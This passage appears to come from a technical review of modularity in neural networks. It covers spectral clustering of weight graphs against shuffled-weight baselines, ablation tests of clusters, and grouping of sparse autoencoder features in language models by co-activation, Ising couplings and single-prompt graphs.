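A network's weights stay fixed after training, unlike an attention graph, which differs for every text. A graph of the weights therefore describes the network itself, and researchers can partition it without any data. They first did so to find out whether ordinary training, with no penalty on layout or wiring, produces structural modules.

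*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) found some evidence of modularity in small image classifiers. It divided each network into four groups of neurons and compared the network's normalised cut with those of 320 copies with shuffled weights. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, all ten networks had a lower cut than every shuffled copy. On CIFAR-10, only one of ten did, and five had a higher cut than all their copies. The paper describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic", though less so than random ones. Filan and colleagues replaced it in 2021 with a study of more training methods and much larger networks.

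### Shuffled weights as a null model

Filan and colleagues apply normalised spectral clustering to their graph of absolute weights, with k, the number of groups, preset to 12. Dividing the normalised cut by 12 gives the average share of a group's edge weight that goes to other groups. For twelve equal groups chosen without regard to the edges, that share would be 11/12, for a cut of about 11. Networks with random initial weights had cuts of 10.2 to 10.4, because spectral clustering finds slightly better groups even in these networks.

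The researchers call a low cut absolute clusterability. For relative clusterability, they compare the cut with those of 50 copies of the network whose weights are shuffled within each layer. The comparison matters because unequal weights can produce a low cut by chance. Suppose two neurons each connect to the same two neurons in the next layer. If all four weights are equal, the lowest normalised cut for two groups is 1.0. If two weights are 1 and two are 0.1, and the strong weights join separate pairs of neurons, the lowest cut is 0.18. Two of the six ways to place the strong weights give 0.18 and the other four give 1.05, so a random shuffle has a one in three chance of giving a cut this low.

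L1 regularisation, which penalises the absolute size of weights, shows the same problem in real networks. Before pruning, MNIST networks trained with it had an average cut of 9.06, compared with 10.02 for networks with no regularisation, but their shuffled copies averaged 6.50. The lower cut therefore doesn't show that L1 promotes modules. L1 leaves a few large weights among many tiny ones, and scattering the large ones at random probably creates many small groups with only weak links between them. In the trained network, the large weights have to form paths from input to output.

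The result also depends on what the shuffle preserves. When Filan and colleagues shuffled only the non-zero weights of pruned networks, which preserves the pattern of connections, the copies had lower cuts than fully shuffled ones. The trained networks had even lower cuts, so both the pattern of connections and the sizes of the weights contribute. But neither shuffle preserves each neuron's degree, so the degrees could explain part of the gap between the trained and shuffled networks.

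With k = 2, none of 40 pruned networks had a lower cut than all its shuffles. This is probably because the clustering divided the networks between layers, and shuffling within layers leaves that division intact. If weights had the same average size throughout the network, separating the inputs and first hidden layer from all later layers would give a cut of about 0.34, close to the observed cuts of 0.31 to 0.33.

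### Results for ordinary training

The small networks in the 2021 study were multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. After the initial training, the researchers pruned most of these networks, gradually setting weights to zero until 90 per cent were zero. They reasoned that pressure to use fewer connections may have made biological networks modular. They also tested dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and L2 regularisation, which penalises squared weights. In convolutional networks, the nodes are channels, each of which applies one set of filters across the image.

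| Network and training | Normalised cut | Average of shuffled copies | Networks below all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP on MNIST, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Same, with dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Same, with L1 | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Same, with L2 | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |
| Small convolutional network on MNIST, unpruned | 10.69 | 10.67 | 0 of 5 |
| Same, pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
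| VGG on CIFAR-10, pruned | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
| Same, with dropout | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

In the MLPs with dropout and pruning, an average of 70 per cent of a group's edge weight connects it to other groups, compared with 77 per cent in shuffled copies. The difference is reliable, but the groups are still far too interconnected to study as separate modules.

Dropout's effect on modularity is surprising, because dropout should encourage each neuron to draw on many others in case some are missing. Lange and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, also found that dropout raised modularity much more than weight penalties did, although their clusters depended heavily on whether they compared units by inputs or by outputs. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) offers a possible explanation. Its networks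 were trained to compute a separate function of each input, and they developed separate modules when the noise in each neuron grew with its activation. The same noise did not produce modules in a linear network. Dropout noise also grows with activation, since switching off a neuron changes its output by the amount of its activation.

Filan and colleagues also tested whether training makes a network clusterable regardless of what it learns, by training MLPs on images of random pixels with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks learned nothing, and after pruning, their cuts matched those of their shuffles (9.34 and 9.33). With 3,000 images, networks without dropout memorised every label, and their cut was 8.75, compared with 9.15 for shuffles. Clusterability therefore comes with learning, but memorising noise produced about as much of it as recognising digits did. A low cut therefore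 does not show that a network has divided its task into meaningful parts.

The "halves" datasets test more directly whether separate sub-problems produce separate groups. Each image contains two narrow digits side by side. In one version, both halves show the same digit, which is also the label. In the other, the digits are independent and the label is the last digit of their sum, so processing the halves separately and then combining the results would help. After pruning, the gap between the network's cut and those of its shuffled versions was 0.72 for independent digits and 0.11 for matching ones. On clothing images, the gap was 0.41 for independent halves and 0.35 for matching ones, but the networks for independent halves had the higher absolute cut. The independent task is also harder, which could affect the weights.

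Two further tests gave conflicting results. Networks that computed 512 polynomials built from the same few terms were clearly more clusterable than their shuffles (8.01 against 9.30). But when the researchers mixed MNIST with images of vertical lines, the cut was between the values for the two datasets. They had predicted that different parts of the network would handle different kinds of image, and that the cut would be lower than for either dataset alone.

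Pruning did not make small convolutional networks more clusterable. Across two datasets and four training methods, none of the 40 pruned networks had a lower cut than all its shuffles. L2 regularisation made unpruned networks strongly clusterable, with a cut of 8.05 against 10.25 on MNIST, but after pruning their cut was higher than in the shuffles. Giving networks separate sub-problems in different input channels made at most a modest difference.

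The researchers then compared six existing networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 100 shuffled copies of each. Five had a lower cut than all their shuffled copies, and the sixth, Inception-V3, had a lower cut than all but one. This is the best evidence that clusterability is not limited to toy networks, though the differences are small. The average group in VGG-16 has 65 per cent of its weight in connections to other groups, compared with 68 per cent in the shuffled copies. For ResNet-50, the figures are 34.4 and 34.9 per cent. This gap is still statistically clear because the shuffled copies of ResNet-50 barely differ from one another.

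A near-zero cut can be misleading too. Some networks trained with L2 regularisation had near-zero cuts because small groups of neurons were almost disconnected from the rest. Dividing by a group's volume has no effect when the weight leaving the group is already zero. Filan and colleagues retrained these networks until the cut was well above zero. This was reasonable, but discarding networks because of their cuts makes the L2 averages harder to interpret. Removing the small groups and clustering the remaining neurons would have avoided this problem.

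### Training a network to form clusters

Instead of measuring clusters after training, one can penalise the Laplacian eigenvalues that indicate them. The justification is Cheeger's inequality. Define the edge expansion φ as the smallest ratio of cut weight to number of nodes, over all groups with at most half the nodes. If λ₂ is the Fiedler value and d the largest degree, then

λ₂/2 ≤ φ ≤ √(2dλ₂)

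For the two triangles in the first section, λ₂ is 0.064 and d is 2.1, so φ must lie between 0.032 and 0.52. It is 0.1/3, or 0.033. The upper bound means that a graph with a small enough λ₂ must have a cut that removes little edge weight relative to the size of the smaller side.

*Fiedler Regularization* (2020) adds δλ₂ to the training loss, where δ sets the penalty's strength. Tam and Dunson extend this work in *Spectral Gap Regularization of Neural Networks* (2023), where they aim to reduce overfitting by removing redundant connections, not to interpret networks. They show that the penalty behaves like an L1 penalty with a different strength for each weight. If u is the Fiedler vector, the strength for the edge between i and j is proportional to (uᵢ − uⱼ)². In the two triangles, the squared difference is 0.61 for the weak edge, at most 0.0007 for any strong edge, and zero for the edge between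 nodes 1 and 2. The penalty therefore removes the weak edge and barely changes the triangles. It strengthens any division the graph already has, whether or not that division is useful for the task.

Filan and colleagues penalise the second, third and fourth eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian, to encourage more than two groups. They tested this on small MLPs that classified MNIST digits reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, training ten networks with the penalty and ten without:

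| Training | Normalised cut | Average of shuffled copies | Networks below all 50 shuffles | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Eigenvalue penalty | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| No penalty, pruned | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Eigenvalue penalty, pruned | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

The paper concludes that the penalty increases both absolute and relative clusterability with little loss of accuracy. But relative clusterability increased only in the pruned networks, where the penalty also lowered accuracy by 3.8 points. Without pruning, accuracy did not fall, but the average cut was higher than in the shuffled networks.

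A network can lower the eigenvalue penalty, like the Laplacian penalty on activations, by rescaling individual ReLU neurons without changing what it computes. To prevent this, Filan and colleagues rescale each hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias to a fixed total size after every training step. They describe this correction only for this penalty. Differences in neuron scaling could also affect their other comparisons, since dropout and L2 regularization may change how weight is distributed between a neuron's inputs and outputs.

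Their other method changes only the starting weights. It gives each hidden neuron one of ten random tags, then multiplies weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and weights between neurons with the same tag by 4.6, which keeps the average weight size the same. On MNIST, the pruned networks had a cut of 5.75, compared with 9.20 for their shuffles, and accuracy was 98.3 per cent instead of 98.4. This gap in cut is the largest for any of the MLPs, and it came from groups assigned at random before training. Strong structural modules therefore need not reflect the structure of a task. A milder version had little effect on small convolutional networks, and none of the VGG networks beat its shuffles.

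### Removing the clusters

A low cut describes only how the neurons are connected. The 2020 paper had already removed single clusters, one layer at a time, and found that removing some of them reduced accuracy more than removing any of 100 random groups of the same size. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) made this test systematic in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. They built one graph from weights and another from squared correlations between activations, and clustered each into 16 groups, or 32 for ImageNet networks. They then split every cluster by layer and compared each piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. Because the random groups match each piece in size and layer, neither size nor depth can explain a difference.

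They measured each cluster's importance and coherence. Importance is the drop in test accuracy when they disconnect the cluster's neurons. Coherence is how consistently the neurons respond to the same thing, and they measured it in several ways. For class coherence, they subtracted the smallest per-class accuracy drop from the largest. The difference is large if the cluster matters for some classes and not for others. For visual coherence, they generated an image to activate the whole cluster as strongly as possible and recorded the strength of the response.

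To combine the comparisons, they ranked each cluster among its 19 random groups and turned the rank into a percentile p, with low values for high importance or coherence. The Fisher statistic for n clusters is

−(1/n) × sum of ln pᵢ

The statistic would average 0.98 if clusters were no different from random groups. A cluster that outranks all 19 random groups has p = 0.025 and contributes 3.69, while one that ranks below them all contributes 0.03. If half the clusters ranked first and half ranked last, the statistic would be 1.86. A high value therefore means that unusually many clusters are important, but the typical cluster may still be unimportant. For this reason, Hod and colleagues also report an average effect, which is 1 when clusters and random groups do equal damage.

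| Network and edges | Importance: Fisher statistic | Importance: average effect | Class coherence: Fisher statistic | Visual coherence: Fisher statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP on MNIST, weights | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.91 | 1.32 |
| MLP on MNIST, correlations | 1.46 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.34 |
| VGG on CIFAR-10, weights | 1.50 | 0.68 | 2.12 | 1.46 |
| VGG on CIFAR-10, correlations | 1.40 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 2.34 |
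| VGG-16 on ImageNet, weights | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.49 | 1.72 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet, correlations | 1.89 | 1.13 | 0.63 | 1.82 |
| ResNet-18 on ImageNet, weights | 1.42 | 0.93 | 1.13 | not tested |
| ResNet-18 on ImageNet, correlations | 1.30 | 0.98 | 0.92 | not tested |

The Fisher statistic for importance was significant in 19 of 20 conditions, which included small convolutional networks and a version that clustered each layer separately, but the average effect was above 1 in only seven. In the VGG network on CIFAR-10 with weight edges, for example, unusually many clusters were important, but the average effect was 0.68, which corresponds to about half the damage of a random group. Clustering can thus help find groups worth investigating, but the fact that it picked out a particular group is poor evidence that the group matters.

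Class coherence was significant in only two of the 20 conditions, and on average the clusters were less class-specific than random groups. Visual coherence was significant in 15. With correlation edges, the clustering method itself partly produces this result, because neurons that are active together are easier to activate with one image. The weight-based results are more informative, though their average effect was small. In VGG-16, the best image activated a cluster about 9 per cent more strongly than a random group.

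Hod and colleagues also tested networks trained to add two digits shown side by side. Most clusters in the first layer responded mainly to one half of the image, more clearly than random groups did. This is the best evidence in either paper that clusters can match parts of a task, although the task was designed to have two separable parts.

Redundancy might explain the importance results. If a cluster contains several copies of one detector, removing the cluster deletes them all, while removing a random group usually leaves some behind. Hod and colleagues reply that clustering by correlations should group copies more easily than clustering by weights, yet the correlation-based clusters were not reliably more important. They also retrained the VGG networks without dropout or L2, which should reduce redundancy, and report similar results. But the paper gives identical numbers for the ablation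 and visualisation tests of these networks, so at least one set must be wrong.

### Weight graphs of language models

These tests are hard to interpret on a transformer because it is unclear what a weight means. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* points out that under superposition, each neuron contributes to several features in ways that depend on context. A large weight between two neurons may therefore matter for only one of those features. No study seems to have compared the weight graph of a whole large language model with shuffled copies, as Filan and colleagues did for image networks, but several have tested parts of the idea.

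Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, cluster one weight matrix at a time and measure the share of squared weight that stays inside clusters. With two clusters, the share was about 0.6 in a CIFAR-10 network, compared with 0.5 for random clusters, and they report similar results for the small language model Pythia-70m. A stricter baseline would cluster a shuffled matrix, because an algorithm that searches for good clusters will usually exceed 0.5 even on random weights. The networks may therefore have less structure than the comparison with 0.5 implies.

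They also trained networks with a penalty to encourage them to keep weight inside preset blocks of neurons. In GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma, these blocks specialised in particular tasks no more than the same blocks in ordinary models did. On CIFAR-10, the blocks specialised in certain classes, but so did those in the network trained without the penalty. The penalty did make the circuits for individual classes smaller, which could make them easier to study.

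*The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) reports that the parameters of a language model related to the transformer develop a positive modularity score during training. A positive score alone is weak evidence of modular structure, since random graphs can also have high modularity. The paper's drawing of the graph's strongest connections suggests a dense core with a sparse periphery rather than several separate groups.

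*Transformer Connectomics* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses attention heads as nodes. It computes a weight-based connection between two heads by multiplying the matrix that determines what the earlier head writes by the one that determines what the later head reads, then measuring the overall size of the product. The communities, however, come from correlations between the heads' activity. In Llama-3.1-8B, each set of four heads in a layer shares some weights by design, which gives a known grouping to compare with the communities. On average, 79.5 per cent of such a set fell into the same community, compared with 68.5 per cent after shuffling. The method therefore detects structure built in by the designers, which is a useful check but provides little evidence about modules that arise in training.

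The shuffled figure is probably so high because the communities are large. Li and colleagues try several values of a resolution parameter, which multiplies the expected share in the modularity score, and keep the partition with the highest score. Raising the parameter can only lower the score of any given partition, so this rule favours the lowest value and therefore the largest communities.

Other recent work bases the graph's edges on what components contribute to the output instead of on weights. *Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* splits the weights into small components and applies spectral clustering to the correlations between the components' importance across inputs. The method recovered the known circuits in synthetic models.

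Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, work at a much larger scale. They use gradients to find the most influential neurons in Llama-3.1-8B for each of ten million prompts, and join neurons that are influential together more often than expected from their individual frequencies. One resulting community has six neurons in six layers and promotes words that start with a vowel after "an". Removing it changed the probability of the model's top prediction by 0.42 on average, while removing six random neurons had almost no effect on most prompts. Removing all but ten of the 86,016 neurons in those layers changed the probability by only 0.08. The ten were the six in the community and four that are influential on more than 20 per cent of all prompts.

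These six neurons are much closer to being a functional module than any cluster in the weight-based studies, because they are necessary and nearly sufficient for a specific behaviour. Such cases cover a minority of what the model does. Communities of up to 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3 per cent of new prompts, and for the contributions of at least twelve layers on 3.3 per cent.

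## Grouping features that are active together

The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) have no weights between them, so researchers usually group them by building a graph from co-activation. The resulting groups contain features that appear together in text, but it is harder to find out whether they also work together.

### Counting shared blocks of text

In *The Geometry of Concepts* (2025, first posted in 2024), Li, Michaud and colleagues built a co-occurrence graph for the language model Gemma-2-2B. They used a layer-12 SAE with about 16,000 features, of which an average of 41 are active per token. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and divided each into at most four blocks of 256 tokens. Two features co-occur if both have a value above 1 somewhere in the same block.

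For any two features, the counts form a two-by-two table. Suppose there are 1,000 blocks:

| | B active | B inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A active | 52 | 88 | 140 |
| A inactive | 88 | 772 | 860 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The count of 52 means little by itself, because two common features will share many blocks by chance. Two unrelated features with these totals would share about 20. The phi coefficient takes this into account. If n₁₁ is the number of blocks where both are active, n₀₀ the number where neither is, and n₁₀ and n₀₁ the numbers where only one is,

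φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(product of the two row totals and two column totals)

Here phi is (52 × 772 − 88 × 88)/(140 × 860), or 0.27. Phi is the ordinary correlation between two variables, each of which is 1 when its feature is active and 0 when it isn't, so it is zero for independent features.

Li and colleagues compared phi with four other affinities, which give very different values for the same table. Jaccard similarity, the number of blocks where both features are active divided by the number where at least one is, is 0.23. The Dice score and the overlap coefficient are both 0.37. The simple matching coefficient, the share of blocks where the features are both active or both inactive, is 0.82, but it would be 0.76 even if the features were independent, because both are usually inactive.

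The choice of similarity measure matters most when one feature is much rarer than the other. If a specific feature is active in 10 blocks, and a broader feature is active in 200 blocks that include those 10, the overlap coefficient is 1, its maximum, while phi is only 0.20. The specific feature may therefore be close to the broader one in a graph built with the overlap coefficient but far from it in a graph built with phi.

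The affinities become the edge weights for spectral clustering with a preset number of groups. (Phi can be negative, so the analyst has to remove or shift negative values before using the Laplacian.)

The length of a block also affects what an edge means. A feature for opening brackets and a feature for the word "return" are never active on the same token, but both are active in many of the same blocks of code. Li and colleagues chose 256 tokens to find features that appear in the same document. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) builds graphs at four scales, from sentences to chapters, and treats co-occurrence as a property of the corpus.

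### Lobes and topics

Li and colleagues call their groups lobes, by analogy with the brain. With two groups, one lobe was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue, such as chat logs and parliamentary debates, and one for scientific papers. All five affinities produced a lobe for code and mathematics.

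The researchers then tested whether features in the same lobe also have similar directions in the model's activation space. They made a second partition by applying spectral clustering to the cosine similarities between directions, without using co-occurrence counts. They compared the two partitions using adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical partitions and averages 0 for chance agreement. Phi gave the closest match, with agreement 954 standard deviations above the average for randomly shuffled labels. A simple classifier also predicted a feature's lobe from its direction, with accuracy 74 standard deviations above its accuracy on random directions.

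Chance can't explain these results, but a large number of standard deviations doesn't mean the agreement is strong. With so many features, the scores of shuffled partitions hardly vary. For two equal halves of n features, the mutual information after shuffling has a standard deviation of about 1/(√2 n). Suppose both methods split 16,384 features into equal halves and agreed on 64 per cent of them, where chance would give 50. Their mutual information would be about 920 standard deviations above the shuffled average, but their adjusted mutual information would be only about 0.06.

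Neither null model tests whether the lobes are simply topics. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 blocks in the table are code and 800 are prose. Features A and B are each active in half of the code blocks and 5 per cent of the prose blocks, independently of each other within each type. Both are then active in 50 code blocks and 2 prose blocks, which gives the table above. Phi is 0.27 across the whole collection but zero within each type. Spectral clustering could put A and B in the same lobe just because both are active more often in code.

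The match with directions is better evidence about the model than co-occurrence alone, because the edges come from two separate sources. It suggests that the model represents code and prose differently, as we would expect from a model that has to predict both. But an SAE learns its directions from activations on text, so if all the activations on code share a component, many of the features active on code may include part of it in their directions. We could check how much of the match is due to topic by computing phi within each type of document.

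A second control would repeat the analysis on an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. In many settings, these SAEs scored about as well as those from trained models, both on reconstruction and on how well automatic explanations fitted their features. A random network still responds differently to different words, so it might well have a lobe for code too.

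Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, give a theoretical reason to expect topics. They assume that a document's vector is a sum of many small contributions, each in the direction of one topic, plus noise. With suitable priors on the amount of each topic, the most probable explanation of the vector is the one that minimises the standard SAE objective with an L1 penalty. They conclude that features are better understood as themes than as directions for steering a model. Their result applies only indirectly to the lobe study, because their model describes whole documents and the study's SAE encodes single tokens, although the study's 256-token blocks bring it closer to whole documents.

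Researchers sometimes want topics. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) groups features as part of a method for describing training data. It measures the mutual information between two features' on-off states, keeps the top 1 per cent of pairs, and applies Leiden, an algorithm that finds communities without a preset number. After groups of fewer than four features are discarded, 814 clusters remain. Mutual information ignores sign, so two features that are active together less often than chance would predict can also have a strong edge.

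Ablation would not easily show whether a lobe is a functional module. A lobe can contain half of all features, and removing a random half would probably ruin the model's output too.

### Features that divide up a continuous concept

Features can also belong together because each represents part of the same concept. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, study concepts with a range of values, such as temperature, age and day of the week. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for these values lie along simple shapes, or manifolds. Temperatures form a line, days a circle and years a helix. Moving an activation along one of these shapes gradually changed the model's predictions, so the shapes affect its behaviour.

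An SAE has to build such a shape from fixed directions with non-negative weights. For a circle centred on the origin, three directions 120 degrees apart can reproduce every point exactly, with at most two active at a time. With twelve directions spaced 30 degrees apart, every point is within 15 degrees of one of them, and that direction alone reproduces about 98 per cent of the squared length on average. Because training penalises active features, using many features, each for its own part of the circle, can be better than reusing a few.

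Bhalla and colleagues call this tiling. Its purest form is shattering, where each feature covers a separate stretch of the manifold. In compact capture, a small fixed group of features represents every point instead. The SAEs they trained on Llama fell between the two, with many redundant features covering overlapping stretches, which they call dilution. Goodfire's introduction to the work, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, gives the example of temperature, where a feature for cold weather is active at one end of the line and a feature for extreme heat at the other.

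Some features belong together but are rarely active together, so a graph based on phi can miss them. If twelve features are each active on 1 per cent of tokens and never on the same token, phi is −0.01 for every pair, close to the 0 expected for unrelated features.

Bhalla and colleagues therefore use an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let sᵢ be +1 if feature i is active and −1 if it is not. The probability of a whole pattern of activity is proportional to

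exp(sum over pairs of Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + sum over features of hᵢsᵢ)

The term hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the association between i and j with all other features held fixed. If feature j switches from inactive to active, the odds that i is active are multiplied by exp(4Jᵢⱼ). A coupling is positive if the features tend to be active together and negative if they exclude each other.

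The code example shows how this separates direct from indirect co-activation. In a model with only features A and B, their coupling is ¼ ln(52 × 772/88²), or 0.41. If the model also includes a feature C that is active on every block of code and no other block, the coupling between A and B falls to zero, because C explains why they appear together. Phi between A and B is still 0.27. A and B each have a coupling of 0.74 with C.

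This works only because C is in the model. If no feature marks code accurately, some of the indirect association will remain in the coupling between A and B. A coupling is a statistical association and doesn't show that one feature affects another. A zero coupling guarantees conditional independence only if every pattern of activity has some chance of occurring. A TopK SAE violates this condition because it always has exactly k active features. The grouping experiment on Llama used BatchTopK, which fixes only the average number across a batch.

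The researchers form groups by applying the Louvain algorithm to the absolute values of the couplings, so features that exclude each other can be in the same group. (Xu's clustering of attention heads adapts this approach.) A smoothness prior on a graph of absolute couplings would push features that exclude each other towards the same activity and could erase the tiling.

Bhalla and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data built from 48 manifolds of eight types, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. They made each data point by adding points from four of the manifolds. The strong couplings formed blocks that matched the true manifolds, most clearly when the SAE had about 8 to 16 active features. Decoding the groups separately reproduced the shapes of all eight types.

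The evidence from Llama is more limited. To compare ways of measuring similarity, the researchers used labelled data to choose three features for each of three concepts: colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (the probability that one feature is active given that another is) both separated the three sets clearly. Cosine similarity between directions and the correlation between activation values did not. The researchers compared the results by eye and used only nine features, so there is little reason to prefer the Ising model over the simpler conditional co-activation.

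The full method, which uses no labels, found separate groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found one for uncertainty in scientific measurements, which the researchers had not looked for. These examples are promising but don't show how many of the other groups are meaningful. Bhalla and colleagues describe recovering manifolds from a trained SAE as "possible but unreliable". They expect spectral clustering of the absolute couplings to find clear groups under compact capture or shattering but not under dilution, which they observed in Llama. They changed the model's predictions by moving its activations along the known manifolds, and did not intervene on the groups the method found.

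The failure of cosine similarity here doesn't contradict the lobe study. A few lobes with thousands of features can differ in their average direction even if direction is a poor way to identify the small set of features that belongs to one concept.

### Semantic modules from single prompts

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, did intervene on their groups. They studied questions that combine a concept with a relation, such as China with its capital city. Instead of counting co-occurrences over a corpus, they built a graph from one prompt at a time, with nodes in every layer of Gemma 2 2B:

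1. Run a prompt that gives three examples and ends "The capital city of China is".
2. In each layer, keep every feature that is among the five most active on any token.
3. Join two features in adjacent layers if their activations across the tokens have a correlation above 0.9.
4. Remove features that are active on more than 1 per cent of tokens in a large corpus, then remove any feature left without an edge.
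5. Treat each connected piece of the graph as a component.

The method does not use spectral clustering or a preset number of groups, although the thresholds affect how many there are. The correlations are calculated over a few dozen tokens at most, so they can be misleading. If two features are each active on the word "China" and nowhere else in the prompt, their correlation is exactly 1, whatever they represent. Step 4 favours such features because it removes common ones. A component may therefore be little more than a list of rare features active on the same word in successive layers. This would help explain why the China components from the capital and currency prompts were identical, and why eight of the ten country components began in the first layer.

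Removing a component nevertheless had a specific effect. The model originally gave "Beijing" a probability of 97 per cent. When Deng and colleagues set the features of the China component to zero, the top predictions became Madrid, Warsaw and Rome, which are still capital cities but not the right one. When they removed the capital component instead, "China" and "Beijing" were among the top three predictions, at under 7 per cent each. We would expect this pattern from two functional modules, but the researchers had chosen these components by looking for such changes.

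The steering experiments are more independent, because they used new prompts without examples. The researchers removed the component for the concept or relation in the prompt and amplified one for a different concept or relation. They counted a success if the model then gave the answer that matched the amplified component:

| Task | New concept | New relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
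| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformation | 48% | 23% | 19% |

For country facts, the components evidently carry much of the information that determines the answer. The larger Gemma 2 9B had similar success rates of 93, 97 and 92 per cent. Steering worked much less well for verb transformations, and never succeeded when only the relation changed to a synonym, an antonym or the past tense. Deng and colleagues suggest that attention heads may handle such relations better than features that promote particular words do.

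The researchers also chose the components by hand, with different rules for different tasks. Automatic descriptions of the features were not reliable enough to guide the choice. For example, none of the components from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain. For translation and verbs, they merged several components to represent a concept or relation, and for verbs they used a separate set for each combination of concept and relation. They think a simple algorithm could replace these choices, but the success rates depend on the choices they made.

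To test whether groups were necessary, Deng and colleagues repeated the country experiment with only the most influential feature for each concept and relation. The success rates were 83, 83 and 75 per cent, which is 10 to 15 points lower than with the groups. Part of this difference could come from changing fewer features at once. A matched control would change the same number of rare features as the group, choosing ones that are active on the same words but outside the component. If that worked equally well, the correlations between layers would have added nothing to a list of the features active on "China".

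The researchers also checked whether removing components harmed the model's answers to other questions:

| Components removed | Accuracy on country facts | Accuracy on translation | Accuracy on verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Word translation | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Verb transformation | 73% | 64% | 63% |

Some of the specificity in the first two rows follows from removing common features in step 4. A rare feature for China is probably inactive when the prompt is about the verb "break", so setting it to zero changes nothing. The country task provides stronger evidence, because removing one relation's component rarely affected questions about another. The verb components are not specific, since removing them reduced accuracy on every task by at least 27 points.

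### When token counts do better

A graph method should also outperform a simpler method that uses the same data. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026) includes such a comparison. It builds a separate graph for each SAE feature, whose nodes are the 30 tokens that appear most often near the feature's strong activations. Two tokens are connected if they appear near each other at least three times.

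A graph kernel scores how similar two graphs are. This one first labels each token by how often it co-occurs with the others. Over three rounds, it averages each token's label with those of its neighbours, weighted by the edges, and then compares how many tokens have each label. The researchers applied it to 2,048 features from the sixth layer of GPT-2 Small, using about 79,000 tokens of generated text in 13 styles, and sorted the features into ten clusters with k-means.

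To evaluate the clusters, they labelled each feature by whether most of its top tokens were symbols, letters, numbers or a mixture. Purity is the share of features that have the most common label in their cluster.

| Basis for clustering | Overall purity | Purity of mainly alphabetic clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Graph kernel | 0.760 | 0.516 |
| Cosine similarity of directions | 0.754 | no such cluster |
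| Token frequencies | 0.854 | 0.749 |

The comparison with directions makes the graph kernel look better than it is. Clustering by direction produced no alphabetic cluster, and its purity was 0.754 both overall and for symbolic clusters. This implies that symbols were the most common label in all ten clusters, so 0.754 is the share of features that are symbolic. Putting every feature into one cluster would give the same purity. The graph kernel improves on that by 0.006, and clustering by token frequencies improves on it by 0.100. The kernel's one alphabetic cluster has 161 features, of which only about 83 are alphabetic.

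Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues also changed the graphs to see which parts mattered. The alphabetic cluster disappeared when they removed the edges, so the edges contribute something. But randomly shuffling the node labels slightly raised the overall purity, from 0.757 to 0.768 on average over ten runs. Comparing features by the overlap between their lists of top tokens, without a graph, gave a purity of 0.839.

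The authors conclude that the graphs complement token frequencies rather than replace them. The test favours token frequencies because a feature's label comes from the same top tokens that the frequency method compares. A graph could still capture relationships that these labels miss. Showing this would require a measure that doesn't come from the token lists, such as whether removing a cluster of features impairs one task more than another.

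## Grouping the components of a circuit and testing the groups by ablation

A co-activation graph links features that are active on the same texts, whether or not one affects the other, while an attribution graph links features by their estimated effects on each other. Each attribution graph describes how a model produced its output on one prompt, so a group of its nodes is a hypothesis about one step of that computation. Researchers can test the hypothesis by removing the group.

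### Attribution graphs and supernodes

The nodes of an attribution graph are the tokens of the prompt, the neurons or features that mattered for the output, and the logits, which are the scores a model gives candidate next tokens before converting those scores into probabilities. The edges estimate how much each node contributed to the others. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe how researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations have replicated and extended work with these graphs.

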